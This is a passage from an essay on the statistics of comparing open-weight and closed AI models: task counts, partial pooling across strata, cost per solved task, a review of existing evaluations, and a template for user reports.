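But repeating each task increases the total number of runs, even though it reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose that half of the 0.30 comes from differences between tasks and half from luck within each task. With four runs per task, the evaluator needs about 590 tasks instead of 940, but 2,350 runs of each model instead of 940. That is worthwhile if experts have to write and grade every task, but not if tasks are plentiful and each run is expensive. With this split, the evaluator needs at least 470 tasks, however many times each is repeated.

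Related tasks give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he accounted for the similarity between questions on the same passage, the standard error was three times as large. Because precision grows only with the square root of the number of tasks, the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,070 unrelated ones. A claims department would have the same problem if it took all its test tasks from a few large claims.

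Showing that two models are equally good takes even more tasks. If the plan treats any gap under 3 points as unimportant, the evaluator can say that the open-weight model has caught up only when the whole margin of error lies between −3 and +3. Even if the measured gap is exactly zero, getting a margin that narrow takes about 1,280 tasks. A trial of 50 tasks that finds "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the models are equally good.

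### Borrowing information from other strata

Few evaluators can run 940 tasks in every stratum. Partial pooling reduces the number needed by using results from the other strata. If Kimi trails in most strata but a small sample shows it far ahead in one, that lead is probably partly luck, so partial pooling moves the estimate for that stratum towards the average. It moves the estimate further when the sample is smaller.

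In the simplest version, the estimate for a stratum is

m + τ² / (τ² + e²) × (g − m)

where g is the gap measured in that stratum, e is its standard error, m is the average gap over all strata, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between strata.

If each of the four scores in the example came from only 100 tasks, the standard error would be 5.5 points. With τ at 5 and the average gap of −2 points, Kimi's 5-point lead on GDP.pdf would shrink to about 1 point, and its 9-point deficit on Humanity's Last Exam would shrink to about 5. The typical error of each estimate would fall from 5.5 points to 3.7.

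This is equivalent to adding d/τ² tasks to every stratum. With τ = 5 points, that is 0.30 / 0.05² = 120 tasks. The next table shows how many of its own tasks a stratum still needs to match the precision of 940 tasks without pooling:

| Standard deviation of the gap between strata | What the other strata are worth | Own tasks still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 480 tasks | 460 |
| 5 points | 120 tasks | 820 |
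| 10 points | 30 tasks | 910 |
| 16 points | 12 tasks | 930 |

Pooling therefore saves a lot when the gap is similar everywhere and almost nothing when it varies widely. The last row of the table assumes about as much variation as there is in GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro across CAISI's nine tests. Pooling would hardly help across subjects as different as maths and hacking, but it might help across several kinds of office work. The table also assumes that the evaluator knows m and τ. With only four strata, the evaluator has to guess both, so the real saving is smaller.

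Pooling is most useful when the samples are very small. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK institute that pools results this way and can work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues warn that analysing each field separately leads people to overstate one model's advantage in a particular field. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests that simple breakdowns without pooling are reasonably stable only when most groups have at least 20 to 30 responses. NIST recommends considering a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, which gave narrower margins than simple averages in its tests but relies on more assumptions.

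Pooling results across kinds of work makes a truly unusual one look more ordinary. If the open-weight model really is excellent at one kind of work, pooling could hide that strength when the sample is small. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw gap next to the pooled one.

### What a solved task costs

A fair comparison would report cost separately, because users differ in how much they would pay for a better model and because prices change. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched three months after Kimi K3, at a price per token one-third lower.

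A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it uses many more tokens than other models. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens on its index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the cost per task, with both models at low effort, as $1.15 for the open-weight Kimi K3 and $0.26 for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work, and took nearly an hour per task.

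Both government institutes compared costs on tasks that both models solved, so that neither model looked cheap because it gave up early. AISI used only the hacking tasks that both models solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

DeepSeek was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs could differ.

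CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini across the set. So how much an open-weight model saves, if anything, depends heavily on which closed model the user would otherwise buy. A user whose work GPT-5.4 mini can handle shouldn't expect anything like AISI's 45-fold saving.

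Comparing models only on tasks they both solve leaves out the cost of failures. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs r, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average cost of an accepted result is (c + r) / p, provided the user can retry after a failure. Suppose a hypothetical open-weight model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a closed one costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. If checking is free, an accepted result costs $4 from the open-weight model and $6.25 from the closed one. If checking each attempt takes $10 worth of someone's time, the costs are $24 and $18.75, and the closed model is cheaper. Automatic checks therefore make cheaper, less reliable models more attractive.

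### How existing evaluations compare

No current evaluation follows all ten steps, though several follow most of them.

| Evaluation | What it does well | What is missing for a general comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chose its tests in advance, by its own account; included private tasks; gave every model the same agent software and token budgets | Has no office work; gives five subjects equal weight, which matches few users' work |
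| AISI on hacking | Separates four levels of difficulty; allows five attempts per task with a fixed token limit; compares costs on tasks both models solve | Covers only hacking; has only eight expert tasks; didn't tune its set-up for open-weight models |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Runs the tests itself; includes private office tasks; reports each test and its cost | Changes its tests and weights often; its cost per task includes failures |
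| GDPval-AA | Tests agents on tasks that resemble real professional work | Combines all the work into one rating |

CAISI's earlier report on DeepSeek gave margins of error only for the overall scores, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 included a standard error for every test. GDPval-AA is the closest of the four to office work, but its rating shows how a model compares with other models rather than how often it succeeds. Using that rating alongside success rates in the formula for Δ would require an arbitrary conversion.

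None of the four is based on a sample of a particular group's work. They are most useful for narrowing the choice to two or three models and suggesting which kinds of work to test. The claims department could reasonably skip maths, where the top models are nearly tied, and focus on long documents and unusual claims.

### Objections

Any list of strata is partly arbitrary, but dividing the work differently matters much less than leaving some of it out. If a company splits "documents" into "contracts" and "reports" and divides the weight according to how much of each it has, the correct total stays the same. On one of Surge AI's workplace tests, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%. If work like that made up just 10% of the office's tasks, including it would turn Kimi's lead of 2.5 points into a deficit of 0.6. Publishing the result for every task lets readers regroup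 the tasks and try other weights.

Outsiders can't check private tests in the same way as public ones, and they have some reason to distrust an evaluator who wants to be taken at its word. There are partial remedies:

- Before the test, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the task files, which reveals nothing about the tasks but later proves that nobody changed them. A dated fingerprint would have helped CAISI show that it had chosen its tests in advance.
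- A second organisation with different interests can run the same tasks.
- The evaluator can publish the tasks once the comparison is over and write new ones for the next.

A public body can also keep the test tasks private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. It will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't soon show how open-weight and frontier models compare on coding or office work.

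Models also change quickly, so a study that takes three months may describe models that people have stopped using. But the strata, tasks, graders and weights can be reused when a new model comes out, and only the new model has to be run. Its scores can be compared with the earlier ones only if the tasks stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July, but *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, also from Artificial Analysis, lists it at 44 on a later version of the index.

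A closed model can also change during the study, so the evaluator should run both models over the same days, alternating between them, and repeat a few early tasks at the end to check for changes. Michaelov and colleagues say they know of no developer of closed models that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and assures them it will stay the same. They advise researchers to record at least the approximate version and the date of each run.

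Finally, the study can be shorter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes rules for ending an evaluation once the results are precise enough. A gap of 20 points would be clear after 50 or 60 tasks, so running all 940 would waste money. The evaluator has to choose the rule before the study begins, because someone who can stop at any moment can wait until chance favors the result they want.

### A template for user reports

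Most people will never run a study like this, but they can make their own reports much more useful by including a few details:

- Models: the exact versions and the dates of use.
- Set-up: the provider, harness, effort setting and any limit on time or money.
- Work: the kind of task, the number of tasks and how the user chose them.
- User: relevant experience, and how closely they supervised the models.
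- Results: how many tasks both models solved, how many only the first solved, how many only the second solved and how many neither solved.
- Checking: who judged the results, how, and whether they knew which model had done the work.
- Cost: the money and time spent, including checking and correcting.
- Interests: any payment or free access from a developer.

An invented report might read: "From 9 to 13 November, a bookkeeper with ten years' experience ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's API and Claude Opus 5.5, both in OpenCode at maximum effort. The task was to enter 40 supplier invoices, taken in the order they arrived, into a spreadsheet. The bookkeeper gave no help during the runs. Both models were right on 28 invoices, only Kimi on 5, only Opus on 3, and neither on 4. A colleague checked every entry without knowing which model had made it. Kimi cost $31 and Opus cost $58, and checking took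 four hours for each. Neither company made any payment."

Two equally good models would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time, so this report doesn't show which model is more accurate. But another bookkeeper could learn from it that both models get roughly four invoices in five right, that someone has to check the results, and that the checking probably costs more than either model.
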